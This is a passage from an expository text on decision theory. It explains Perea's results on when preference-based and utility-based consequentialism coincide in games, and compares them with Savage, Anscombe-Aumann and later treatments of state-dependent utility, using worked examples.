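and each bracket on the right is again a preference intensity in a single state. For the two bets, the sum is the intensity of the prize over nothing given heads, which is 3, plus the intensity of nothing over the prize given tails, which is −1. If utility depended only on the prize, these two numbers would cancel. Perea leaves the extension of his theorems to other consequence structures as an open problem. The loop test supplies an extension of Theorem 4.1, since it applies to any finite table.

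Theorem 4.2 is harder to extend, because testing pairs in isolation may no longer be enough. Take the stallholder who cares only about her takings, and give her these utilities:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ice cream** | £200: 4 | £100: −2 |
| **Umbrellas** | £100: −1 | £200: 3 |
| **Rent out the stall** | £140: 0 | £140: 0 |

The table is already measurable for ice cream and renting, and for umbrellas and renting. For ice cream and umbrellas, adding 1 to the rainy column gives £200 a utility of 4 and £100 a utility of −1 in both rows. Every pair therefore passes the loop test on its own, even with diagonal links included.

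At a 30% chance of sun, ice cream has an expected utility of −0.2, so she prefers renting out the stall to selling ice cream. At a 70% chance of sun, umbrellas have an expected utility of 0.2, so she prefers selling umbrellas to renting out the stall. But in both cases she is choosing between £140 for certain and a 30% chance of £200 with £100 otherwise, so she violates preference-based consequentialism. No pair of her acts violates it in isolation, so we can find the violation only by comparing ice cream at one belief with umbrellas at another. With terminal histories as consequences, we could have replaced this comparison by comparisons within pairs, because two strategies that induce the same lottery at different beliefs must also induce it at each other's beliefs. We can't do that here, because umbrellas at a 30% chance of sun bring in £200 with probability 70%.

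## Games in which the two conditions coincide

In the neighbours' dispute, the only loop runs through three strategies, so testing Ann's strategies two at a time does not detect it. In many other games, a player who passes the loop test for each pair of strategies also passes it for all of them together, because two strategies are enough to form every loop that matters. Perea's Theorem 5.1 lists three kinds of game in which this happens.

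The theorem takes terminal histories as the consequences. It assumes that the player's preferences have an expected utility representation and that she has no weakly dominated strategies. Under these assumptions, she satisfies preference-based consequentialism exactly when she satisfies utility-based consequentialism, provided that at least one of the following holds:

- The player has only two strategies.
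- The game form has observed past choices.
- The game form has only two players and satisfies perfect recall.

We can check the listed conditions from the rules of the game alone, but the two assumptions about preferences depend on the player. Even in these games, the preference condition doesn't guarantee a utility table, since *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* shows that consequentialism in this framework is compatible with preferences that violate expected utility.

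### A phone call or a letter

Perea illustrates the proof with a game in which one player chooses between two actions, and the other sees the choice and responds. Suppose that you want to make peace with Barbara after the quarrel, and can either phone her or write to her. If you phone, she will be friendly or cold. If you write, she will ignore the letter or answer it. Her strategy specifies both responses, so there are four states:

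| | Friendly, would ignore | Friendly, would answer | Cold, would ignore | Cold, would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone** | z1 | z1 | z2 | z2 |
| **Write** | z3 | z4 | z3 | z4 |

Under one belief, you give even odds to "friendly, would ignore" and "cold, would answer", so you are sure that exactly one approach will work. Under another, you give even odds to "friendly, would answer" and "cold, would ignore", so you think that both will work or neither will. Under both beliefs, phoning gives you an even chance of z1 and z2, and writing gives you an even chance of z3 and z4. The beliefs differ only in how Barbara's two responses are correlated, and a consequentialist should not care about that, because you will see only one response.

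Subtracting the utility of writing from the utility of phoning gives a difference for each state. If utility depends only on terminal histories, the differences in the first and last columns must add up to the same total as those in the two middle columns, because both totals equal w(z1) + w(z2) − w(z3) − w(z4).

Suppose the four differences are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Both sums are zero, and suitable utilities are 3 for a friendly call, −1 for a cold one, 0 for an ignored letter and 2 for an answered one.

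If we change the last difference to −2, the outer columns sum to 1 and the middle columns still sum to 0. You then prefer phoning by an expected utility of 1/2 under the first belief but are indifferent under the second. The lotteries are the same under both beliefs, so you violate the preference condition as well as the utility condition.

### Why equal rankings force equal differences

The two beliefs were enough to show the violation in that example, but they aren't always. Suppose the differences are 4, 2, −1 and −2. The outer columns sum to 2 and the middle columns to 1, so no list of utilities for terminal histories produces these differences. Yet you prefer phoning under both beliefs, as the preference condition requires. That condition restricts only the direction of your preference, so we still have to show that it also makes the expected differences equal.

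We can do this by mixing both beliefs with a third one at which you prefer writing. Certainty that Barbara would be cold on the phone but would answer a letter is such a belief. If we give it a weight of 1/4, we get these two mixtures:

| | Friendly, would ignore | Friendly, would answer | Cold, would ignore | Cold, would answer | Phoning minus writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From the first belief** | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
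| **From the second belief** | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 |

Under both mixtures, phoning gives you a 3/8 chance of a friendly call, and writing gives you a 5/8 chance of an answer. But you prefer phoning under one and writing under the other, which violates the preference condition.

The same method works in general. Let D(β) be the expected utility of strategy a minus that of strategy b at belief β. Suppose that each strategy induces the same lottery at β as at β′, but D(β) > D(β′) > 0. Since a does not weakly dominate b, there is a belief γ with D(γ) < 0. Mixing γ into both beliefs with the same weight 1 − λ gives the differences

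λ · D(β) + (1 − λ) · D(γ) and λ · D(β′) + (1 − λ) · D(γ).

As we lower λ from 1, the second expression becomes negative before the first does. For values of λ between these two points, the player prefers a to b at one mixture and b to a at the other, although the lotteries are the same at both. If D(β) and D(β′) are both negative, we instead use a belief at which she prefers a. If they have different signs, or only one is zero, the original beliefs already show a violation. A player who satisfies the preference condition must therefore have D(β) = D(β′).

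Perea proves this in his appendix. He starts with a belief that gives every state positive probability and makes the player indifferent between the two strategies. (He had already shown that such a belief exists when neither strategy weakly dominates the other.) He then moves this belief slightly in the direction from β′ to β. The lotteries stay the same, so the player must still be indifferent, which is possible only if D(β) = D(β′).

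Both arguments fail if phoning weakly dominates writing. For example, if the differences are 4, 2, 2 and 1, you would prefer phoning at every belief. The outer columns sum to 5 and the middle columns to 4, but no one could infer this inequality from your rankings.

### From one square to every loop

In the game with Barbara, the links between the states form a square. Phoning links the two states in which she would be friendly and the two in which she would be cold. Writing links the two in which she would ignore a letter and the two in which she would answer it. The two kinds of link alternate around the square.

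The same argument applies to any loop made of links for two strategies, a and b. Such a loop alternates between stretches of a-links and stretches of b-links. Let one belief give equal probability to the states where a stretch of a-links begins, and another give equal probability to the states where one ends. Strategy a leads to the same terminal history throughout each of its stretches, so it induces the same lottery at both beliefs. Strategy b also induces the same lottery at both, because its stretches begin where those of a end. The expected differences at the two beliefs must therefore be equal. Writing this equality in terms of utilities shows that the demands round the loop sum to zero.

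Loops with more than two strategies cause no problems in these games. Perea shows that in each connected piece of the drawing, we can choose two strategies such that at least one of them links any two states that some strategy links. Suppose you could also visit Barbara, who might or might not let you in. A visit links two states that differ only in how she would respond to a letter, but so does a phone call. These two links form a loop with only two strategies, so the preference condition makes their requirements equal and we can replace one link with the other. After enough replacements, only the two chosen strategies remain in the loop.

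If the player has only two strategies, there is nothing to show. In the other two cases, we use the fact that linked states need only differ at one information set h of one opponent, apart from what follows it. A strategy links two such states if play never reaches h when the player uses it.

When players observe past choices, h contains a single history. If the moves of the other opponents prevent play from reaching h, every strategy of the player provides the link. Otherwise, only her own moves can prevent it, so she must move before h. We choose two strategies that take different actions wherever she might make her first move. Only one action there leads towards h, so at least one of the two strategies avoids h.

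In a two-player game with perfect recall, h may contain several histories, but the player has only one opponent, and he remembers his own moves. Play therefore reaches h exactly when his strategy and her strategy both allow it. Linked states both allow h, so a strategy of hers links them exactly when it rules out h whatever he does. Perea shows that, within one piece of the drawing, the opponent makes the same moves before every information set at which linked states first differ. Any strategy of his that allows one of these sets therefore allows them all.

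If there is only one such earliest set, a strategy that avoids it also avoids everything after it and provides every link in the piece. If there are several, we pick two of them, h1 and h2, and for each, a strategy of hers that allows it. If h is h1 or comes after it, the strategy that allows h2 avoids h. Otherwise, the strategy that allows h1 avoids h, because it leads play to h1.

### What goes wrong with Ann, Bob and Carol

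The neighbours' dispute meets none of the three conditions, because Ann has three strategies, there are three players, and Carol does not know how the dispute reached her.

Carol's decision makes no difference when Ann and Bob agree. If Bob would write "fence", Ann can keep the dispute from Carol only by proposing a fence, and if he would write "hedge", only by proposing a hedge. Linking the states that differ only in Carol's decision therefore requires both proposals. Bob's word matters whenever Ann makes a proposal, so linking the states that differ only in his word requires the third strategy, referring the dispute to Carol. No two strategies provide all four links of the square.

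If Carol learned how the dispute had reached her, she would have three separate decisions to make, one after a referral and one after each of the two kinds of failed negotiation. The game form would then be one with observed past choices, so the two conditions would coincide.

Reducing the number of players to two does not by itself make the conditions coincide. If a single opponent wrote Bob's word and later made Carol's decision, still without knowing how the dispute had got there, Ann's decision table would be the same and the two conditions would still differ. The two-player case of the theorem therefore needs perfect recall, which rules out this example because the opponent has forgotten his own word by the time he makes the decision.

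### Which games the theorem covers

Players observe past choices when they take turns in full view, as in chess or bargaining by alternating offers. The same is true when they move simultaneously and then see what everyone did, including in any finitely repeated game of this kind. If everyone moves once and at the same time, as in a sealed-bid auction, there are no past choices to observe. Each cell of the decision table then has its own terminal history, and neither condition excludes any preferences.

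The two-player case adds games with hidden moves, such as Battleship, in which each player secretly places a fleet. Card games are harder to include because Perea's game forms contain no chance moves. If we treat the shuffled deck as an extra player, two-person poker becomes a three-player game with hidden moves, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the player has only two strategies. The same restriction applies to a committee of three that votes in several rounds without revealing the individual votes.

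The assumption about weakly dominated strategies excludes many players in the games just listed. Suppose a player who knows the full history can end the game with either of two moves, leading to z or z′. If two of her strategies allow this history and differ only in the move they choose there, they lead to the same terminal history unless play reaches that history, in which case one leads to z and the other to z′. If she satisfies the preference condition and is not indifferent between z and z′, one of the two strategies weakly dominates the other.

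Barbara is in this position. If she would rather be friendly on the phone than cold, being cold is part of a weakly dominated strategy, so the theorem covers you but not her. It also doesn't cover a chess player who prefers winning to drawing, since she may have to choose between a move that gives checkmate and one that gives stalemate. In games where players take turns and see every move, the theorem therefore excludes any consequentialist who might face a final choice that matters to her.

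### Beyond the theorem's assumptions

Perea's conditions on the game form are sufficient for the two forms of consequentialism to coincide, but not necessary. For example, a game in which three players each choose among three actions, one after another and without seeing the earlier choices, meets none of the conditions. But every combination of strategies leads to a different terminal history, so there are no links between states and the two forms coincide. Perea asks whether the conditions can be sharpened until they are both necessary and sufficient. Such a condition would have to distinguish games like this one from the neighbours' dispute.

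He also leaves it unclear whether the theorem extends to weakly dominated strategies. It does for a player with only two strategies. Suppose a is at least as good as b in every state. By a standard result on linear inequalities, either some utilities for terminal histories make a better than b in exactly the states where she prefers a and equal to b in the others, or there are two beliefs under which each strategy induces the same lottery, although she prefers a at one belief and is indifferent at the other. The preference condition rules out the second possibility.

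With three strategies, the equivalence can fail even if past choices are observed and there are only two players. The following counterexample does not come from Perea's paper, but it is easy to check. Suppose you can send Barbara flowers, phone her or do nothing, and she has a move only if you phone:

| | Would be friendly | Would be polite | Would be cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send flowers** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
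| **Phone** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Do nothing** | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Sending flowers dominates doing nothing, so your ranking of those two strategies never changes. Because the lottery from phoning also determines your whole belief, you satisfy the preference condition.

Suppose some list of utilities for terminal histories represented your preferences, with 0 for sending flowers. You are indifferent between flowers and a polite call, so a polite call also has utility 0. You are indifferent between flowers and an even chance of a friendly or a cold call, so a friendly call has utility t and a cold call has utility −t, for some positive t. You are indifferent between doing nothing and phoning when Barbara is equally likely to be polite or cold, so doing nothing has utility −t/2. But you are also indifferent between doing nothing and phoning when she has a 1/5 chance of being friendly and a 4/5 chance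 of being cold, so doing nothing has utility −3t/5. Doing nothing cannot have both utilities, so no such list exists.

You always prefer sending flowers to doing nothing, but the strength of this preference depends on how Barbara would have answered the phone. This dependence shows up only in your comparisons with phoning, not in your direct ranking of flowers against doing nothing. Any extension of the theorem to weakly dominated strategies therefore needs a further assumption about the game or the preferences.

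For consequences other than terminal histories, another case that Perea leaves open, Theorem 5.1 can fail even when all three conditions on the game hold. Suppose that a stallholder and a rival choose their goods at the same time, and that only her takings count as consequences:

| | Rival sells soup | Rival sells ice cream | Rival sells umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ice cream** | £200: 2 | £0: 0 | £200: 2 |
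| **Soup** | £0: 0 | £100: 1 | £100: 0 |

The seller has two strategies, selling ice cream and selling soup, and neither is weakly dominated. The probability of earning £0 from ice cream is the probability that the rival sells ice cream, and likewise for soup, so the two lotteries together determine her belief. The lotteries also cannot be swapped between the goods, because ice cream never earns £100 and soup never earns £200. The preference condition therefore excludes nothing.

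But she prefers £200 to £0 with intensity 2 and £100 to £0 with intensity 1, so if her utility depended only on her takings, she would prefer £200 to £100 with intensity 1. When the rival sells umbrellas, she prefers £200 to £100 with intensity 2. Because there are only two strategies and neither is dominated, her rankings determine these intensities up to a common factor, so no utility function for money represents her preferences.

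## How Savage's framework obtains a utility on consequences

The stallholder with a rival has a utility table but no utility function for money, which cannot happen to anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms. From a single ranking of acts, Savage derives a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and ranking the acts by expected utility gives the same order. He derives more than Gilboa and Schmeidler or Perea do, but he requires people to rank far more acts.

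In Savage's own example, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe the consequences by the number of eggs in the omelette and whether there is a saucer to wash:

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette |
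| **Break it into a saucer first** | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

The cook has three options, but for Savage every function from states to consequences is an act. The table contains five different consequences and two states, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 acts. She has to rank all of them, including one that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

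### Savage's axioms

Savage labelled his axioms P1 to P7. P1 requires a person's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive, and P5 rules out indifference among all acts. P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts yield the same consequences outside some event (a set of states), her ranking of them depends only on what they yield if the event occurs. This lets us define her preferences given an event.

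P3 and P4 make utility independent of the state. P3 uses *constant acts*, which yield the same consequence in every state. If an agent prefers the constant act that yields x to the one that yields y, she must also prefer x to y given any event, except *null* events, which she treats as impossible. Someone who prefers a sun hat to an umbrella if it is sunny, but an umbrella to a sun hat if it rains, violates P3.

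P4 requires that someone who would rather bet on rain than on sun when the prize is £10 also prefer the bet on rain for any other prize. A person can satisfy P3 and still violate P4. Suppose she would be glad to have £10 or a picnic basket in any weather, but the basket is much more useful to her in the sun. She may then bet on rain when the prize is money and on sun when it is the basket, so her bets give conflicting evidence about which event she thinks more likely.

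P6 requires that, whenever she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so small that changing what either act yields on any one of them does not affect her preference. (P7 is a technical condition for acts with infinitely many consequences.)

As Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018) note in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, Savage obtains the probabilities from acts with two possible consequences, and the utilities from acts with finitely many. The agent's preferences between bets rank the events from least to most likely, and P4 ensures that this order does not depend on the prize. P6 makes it possible to turn the order into numbers. Suppose the agent regards all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 300 of them, but would rather bet on any 301 of them than on rain, then her probability of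 rain lies between 300/1024 and 301/1024, and longer sequences narrow this range.

Savage then shows that she must be indifferent between any two acts that induce the same lottery under these probabilities. Her ranking of acts therefore determines a ranking of lotteries. This ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so their theorem gives the utilities of consequences.

P3 and P4 are necessary for this because expected utility combines probabilities and utilities by ordinary multiplication and addition. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern prove that if we may replace these operations with others, and the numbers with other scales, every ranking of acts has a representation with utilities on consequences. This includes the ranking of the person with the picnic basket, and even intransitive rankings.

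### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler derivation that uses gambles with known odds. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over consequences to each state. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes this as a horse race, whose odds are a matter of opinion, followed by a spin of a roulette wheel, whose odds everyone knows. The winning horse determines which lottery the person gets, and the wheel determines the consequence. Because the wheel supplies as many probabilities as we need, a finite number of states is enough.

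To mix two acts f and h in some proportion, we mix the lotteries that they yield in each state. In the usual modern version, the first three axioms carry over von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions from lotteries to acts:

- The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
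- f is at least as good as g exactly when a mixture of f with h is at least as good as a mixture of g with h in the same proportion.

These axioms imply that the person ranks acts by a sum Σ U(s, f(s)) over the states, where f(s) is the lottery that f yields in state s, and each U(s, ·) is linear in the probabilities of the lottery. The sum contains neither a belief about the states nor a utility that depends only on consequences. For example, U may be higher for a sun hat than for an umbrella when the state is sun, and lower when it is rain.

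*Monotonicity* rules this out. If the person finds the lottery f(s) at least as good as g(s) for every state s, comparing them as constant acts, she must find f at least as good as g. Now consider two acts that differ only in one state. By monotonicity, the function for that state must rank lotteries in the same way as she ranks constant acts, unless it is indifferent among all lotteries because the state is null. Two linear functions that rank all lotteries in the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, so we can write

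U(s, ℓ) = m(s) · u(ℓ) + k(s)

for any lottery ℓ, with one function u for all the states. The k(s) are column constants and do not affect the ranking. If we require that the person is not indifferent among all acts, at least one m(s) is positive. Dividing each m(s) by the sum of them all gives numbers that add up to 1, and Anscombe and Aumann take these as her probabilities.

### Why state-independence is partly a convention

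The number m(s) measures how much a better consequence in state s matters to the person. It may be large because she thinks the state likely or because she cares more about what she gets in that state, and her ranking of acts is not enough to distinguish these two reasons.

Suppose that there are two states, and that Ruth gives each of them probability 1/2 and has the utility function u. If an act yields x in the first state and y in the second, its expected utility is

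½ · u(x) + ½ · u(y).

Her brother gives the states probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Every consequence has utility 2u for him in the first state and 2u/3 in the second. For him, the act has an expected utility of

¼ · 2u(x) + ¾ · ⅔u(y) = ½ · u(x) + ½ · u(y).

We can replace an agent's probabilities β(s) with any other positive probabilities q(s) if we also multiply her utilities in state s by β(s)/q(s). The new probabilities and utilities give the same ranking of all acts as the old ones, including constant acts and acts that yield lotteries.

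In the theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann, the probabilities are unique only among representations in which utility is the same in every state. P3, P4 and monotonicity restrict preferences, as the examples of the sun hat and the picnic basket show. But a person who ranks consequences the same way in every state may still care more about them in some states than in others, so using the same utility function in every state is a choice of representation.

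Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that this choice can depend on how we describe the prizes. In a version of their example with simpler numbers, a dollar will buy either 300 yen or 100 yen next year, and Ruth ranks small dollar prizes by their average, with equal weights on the two states. If we describe the prizes in dollars and assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. If we describe the prizes in yen and assume the same about a yen, we divide the weights by 300 and 100, so her probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4. Her preferences satisfy the axioms in either currency, but the probabilities we attribute to her depend on which currency we treat as having constant value.

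### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, a man's beloved wife is dangerously ill, and money would mean little to him if she died. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reverses the roles. A neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together.

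Suppose she gives her husband a 10% chance of recovery, and money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. A bet that pays £100 if he recovers then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 × 100 = 30. She is indifferent between this bet and a certain £25, which has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 × 25 + 0.9 × 25 = 30. An observer who assumes that money has the same utility in both states will conclude that she gives her husband a 25% chance. The observer could not detect this mistake from her choices between monetary acts, because they satisfy all the axioms.

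Tsakas reports that Savage called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have since denied that there is a problem. They argue that if we only want to predict her choices among bets, a probability of 25% with constant utilities works as well as a probability of 10% with variable ones. Tsakas replies that people often want to know beliefs for other purposes. An investor asks an expert about house prices to make her own decisions, and has no interest in whether the expert will buy a house. A researcher who wants to know if Democrats and Republicans hold different beliefs about an election has to separate what they expect from what they hope for.

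### Proposals for identifying the belief

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also asking the person how she would rank acts if the states had stated probabilities. The wife would find the £100 bet as good as £75 for certain if she supposed that her husband had an even chance of recovery. That corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and since the supposed odds are even, money must be worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Her actual price of £25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Dividing these by three gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability that he recovers. This method works only if she keeps her actual tastes when she imagines different probabilities.

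Jacques Drèze, whose book included Aumann's letter, considered people who can influence which state occurs and so reveal something about which state they prefer. Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999) designed mechanisms for eliciting beliefs. Tsakas explains that two of their three mechanisms require utility in each state to be bounded and only approximate the belief, getting closer to it as the stakes grow without limit. Large stakes are expensive with real money, and using imaginary money makes the results less reliable.

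Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets on a second uncertain matter, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. If she cares about his health but not about which he received, then once we fix whether he recovers, money is worth the same to her whichever he received. We can therefore use bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he received the placebo, given that he recovers and given that he does not.

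Say the answers are 1/4 and 9/16. Let r be her probability that he recovers in the trial. The overall probability of the placebo is 1/2, so

r · 1/4 + (1 − r) · 9/16 = 1/2,

which gives r = 1/5. Her probability that he receives the placebo and recovers is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. Dividing this by 1/2 gives 1/10, her probability that he recovers if he receives the placebo. Since the placebo has no effect, this is also her probability that he would recover without any trial.

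When there is no trial, another proxy may work. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is an even chance that the doctor's diagnoses are worthless. We still have to assume that the wife doesn't care about the proxy once she knows her husband's health. This would fail if, for example, the drug had unpleasant side effects, and we cannot confirm it from her bets. Tsakas accepts that his assumption is no more testable than Savage's, but points out that a researcher can choose a proxy to suit the case, whereas Savage's assumption has to hold for whatever states interest us.

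### When beliefs are given

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind add a ranking at one stated belief to the person's actual ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework contains a ranking at every stated belief, so a change in the utilities can't be offset by a change in the probabilities. The seller's sandwiches had utility 4 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and the soup had 0 and 1. If we double the utilities in the sun and multiply those in the rain by 2/3, the two goods tie when the chance of sun is 1/13 instead of 1/5. At a 10% chance of sun, soup was better with the old utilities (0.9 against 0.4), but sandwiches are better with the new ones (0.8 against 0.6).

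In this framework, then, we cannot multiply different columns by different numbers. Whether column constants can make a utility table measurable with respect to consequences therefore depends on the person's preferences. In the earlier coin bet, the prize had utility 3 after heads and 1 after tails. If we saw only that person's choices at even odds, we could describe her as Savage would, as valuing the prize equally in both states but thinking that heads has a 75% chance. When we know that she believes the odds are even, this description is false, and she violates both forms of consequentialism.

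We can tell whether a person satisfies the restriction only as well as we know her beliefs. Suppose an experimenter always records a person's odds on heads as a third of what they are. If she values a prize equally after heads and after tails, she is indifferent between betting on either when she thinks the odds are even, which he records as a 25% chance of heads. He will conclude that the prize is worth three times as much to her after heads, and so wrongly decide that she violates consequentialism. With a fair coin, he can avoid this mistake by telling her the odds. In a game, the states are other people's strategies, and he may have to infer her beliefs from bets that she likes or dislikes for reasons other than the odds.

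### Constant acts and the strategies of a game

Savage's theory also needs acts that nobody could perform. The neighbours' dispute has eight terminal histories and four states, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 functions from states to terminal histories, but Ann has only three strategies. None of her strategies is a constant act, and the rules of the game make most constant acts impossible. For example, Ann cannot end the game with an agreed fence if Bob would write "hedge".

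If Ann ranked all 4,096 functions, P3 would exclude the preferences in Perea's counterexample. P3 would require the four contradictory comparisons of terminal histories to agree with her ranking of constant acts, which would then contain a cycle and violate P1. But Ann ranks only her three strategies, so we cannot formulate P3 for her. She would conflict with Savage's axioms only if she also had preferences over acts outside the game.

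Pivato and Vergopoulos object to this requirement outside games as well. They imagine a doctor choosing between drugs whose effects vary continuously with a patient's blood chemistry. No drug makes the patient's health jump at some exact cholesterol count, so they think it may be misleading to suppose that the doctor has preferences over drugs that would. They derive a belief and a continuous utility function on outcomes from her preferences among feasible acts, conditional on events that she can observe. Feasible acts must be continuous and may face further restrictions.

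Another difficulty is how much detail to include in a consequence. Suppose the wife's consequences are sums of money. Constant acts then make sense, since she can receive £100 whether or not her husband recovers, but her utility for £100 depends on whether he does. We could include his health in the consequence, so that "£100 and a healthy husband" has the same utility whenever it occurs. But a constant act would then have to yield a healthy husband in the state where he remains paralysed. Bradley (2006) makes the general point in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* that consequences specific enough to imply the state capture every way in which the state affects their value, but are incompatible with Savage's assumption that every function from states to consequences is an act.

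Savage was willing to accept such acts, and wrote in his reply to Aumann that he could contemplate the wife's dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. But even if one can imagine such an act, it is hard to say what would make an answer about it right or wrong. Perea's framework avoids the problem because a consequence only has to be possible in the states where some strategy yields it. The finer consequence structure for the quarrel with Barbara is therefore no harder to use than the realization-based one.

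### Luce and Krantz's conditional decisions

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, quotes Savage asking whether it is good to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being". Several later theories drop one or both assumptions by letting people compare what happens under different events.

Duncan Luce and David Krantz wanted to allow for acts that affect what can happen, so in 1971 they let the person rank *conditional decisions*, which assign consequences only to the states in some event. Someone who takes the plane cannot have a car crash on the way, so her act needs no consequence in the states where she crashes. Spohn rejects this reading because, if the event is that she takes the plane, the theory assigns a probability to her own choice. He argues that such probabilities have no role in decision-making,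 since a person offered a bet on what she will do ignores the odds and considers only whether the prize is worth doing it for. He therefore interprets a conditional decision as an ordinary act considered on the supposition that the person has learned that the event occurs.

From the ranking of conditional decisions, Luce and Krantz derive a probability for events and an expected utility for conditional decisions. Suppose that A and B are events that cannot both occur, and that a decision follows f if A occurs and g if B occurs. Its expected utility is

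P(A | A or B) · U(f given A) + P(B | A or B) · U(g given B).

The stallholder can now say whether she would rather sell sandwiches given sun or sandwiches given rain, which her ordinary rankings did not determine. The new comparisons also separate probability from utility. Suppose she finds £100 in the sun as good as £120 in the rain, and £10 in the sun as good as £20 in the rain. Then moving from the lower sum to the higher one is equally valuable to her in both states. If she prefers £100 in the sun and £20 in the rain to £10 in the sun and £120 in the rain, she must think sun is more likely.

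Utility need not depend on consequences alone in this theory. Luce and Krantz showed that it depends only on consequences if each consequence is equally good given any event. Spohn adds conditions for two more general cases. If the utility difference between any two consequences is the same given any event, utility is the sum of a number for the state and a number for the consequence. Without this restriction, and under a mild technical condition, utility is a function of the state and the consequence together.

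Perea's utility-based consequentialism corresponds to the case where utility is the sum of a number for the consequence and a number for the state. The number for the state is a column constant, meaning it is the same for every act, so someone who prefers sunny days to rainy ones whatever she sells can still satisfy his condition. But she would violate the stricter requirement that each consequence be equally good given any event.

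### Bolker, Jeffrey and Bradley on propositions

Jeffrey ranked propositions of every kind, and Ethan Bolker provided axioms for the ranking. "It rains", "I sell soup" and "I earn £200" are all propositions, so states, acts and consequences are objects of the same type. The theory derives a probability and a *desirability* for each proposition. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Jeffrey's theory thus allows acts to influence events, but Spohn rejects it because it assigns probabilities to acts.

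We must choose which propositions count as consequences before we can ask whether desirability depends only on consequences, because the axioms don't specify which ones do. For instance, the desirability of earning £200 is an average of the desirabilities of earning it in the sun and earning it in the rain, which may differ.

Bradley extends the ranking to conditional prospects, such as the prospect that the trip to the seaside will be cancelled if it rains tomorrow. He can then express one of Savage's acts as a combination of conditionals: consequence C1 if X1 is the case, C2 if X2 is the case, and so on. His axioms give this combination a desirability of

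Σ P(Xi) · V(Xi and Ci),

where V is the desirability function. The formula is an expected utility, but what it averages is the value of each state and consequence together. Bradley therefore recovers Savage's way of evaluating acts without requiring utility to depend only on consequences, and his representation theorem still determines the probabilities uniquely.

### Consequences derived from a ranking of events

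Samet and Schmeidler also rank events, but they keep Savage's acts and consequences. They begin with a single act that the person has already chosen. Each state then includes the consequence of that act, and one event is more desirable than another if she would be happier to learn that it had occurred. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. She may hope that Alice rather than Bob handles it, because Alice is more likely to accept it.

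Their axioms include a way to tell which of two events Eve thinks more likely. Suppose that she finds events E and F equally desirable, and that H is a more desirable event that overlaps with neither. If she would be happier to learn "E or H" than "F or H", she must think E less likely than F, since H is then more probable given "E or H" than given "F or H". A further axiom requires that this comparison not depend on the choice of H.

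The seven axioms hold if and only if some probability P and some utility function on consequences represent the ranking, with the desirability of an event equal to expected utility conditional on that event. Utility depends only on consequences because one axiom requires a consequence to be exactly as desirable as any non-null part of it. If acceptance is a consequence, Eve must be as pleased to learn that the journal has accepted her paper as to learn that it has accepted her paper and that Alice handled it.

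This also lets an observer discover the consequences from the ranking. A consequence is an event that is as desirable as each of its non-null parts, but more or less desirable than some larger event that contains it. "Alice handles the paper" fails this test because some parts of it are better than others. In the case of the wife, the test can also detect something Savage's axioms miss, which is that having £100 is not one of her consequences. She would be happier to learn that she had £100 and a healthy husband than that she had £100. However, an observer can no longer rely on her choices, since nobody can choose whether her husband recovers. Samet and Schmeidler suggest using people's own reports of what they hope for, and perhaps measurements of brain activity.

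A ranking of events under one act doesn't fully determine the belief. Suppose Eve assigns probability 1/3 to each of rejection, revision and acceptance, with utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Learning that the journal has either accepted or rejected the paper then has an expected utility of 1/2, the same as learning that it wants a revision. Samet and Schmeidler show that probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, represent the same ranking. Given that the paper was either accepted or rejected, the probability of acceptance is now 3/4, so the expected utility again equals that of a revision. Eve's ranking of events would therefore be the same if she were more optimistic about her chances and had less to gain from acceptance over revision.

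To remove this ambiguity, Samet and Schmeidler compare how she would rank events under different acts. They require that the same events are null under every act and that two events keep their order if the acts agree on both. The relation "at least as likely as" must also be consistent between acts. A single probability and a utility function with a fixed zero and unit then represent all the rankings. The family of acts must contain every function under which each consequence has a chance of occurring. It need not contain any constant acts, but it includes far more than the strategies of a game.

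## Hammond's argument from decision trees

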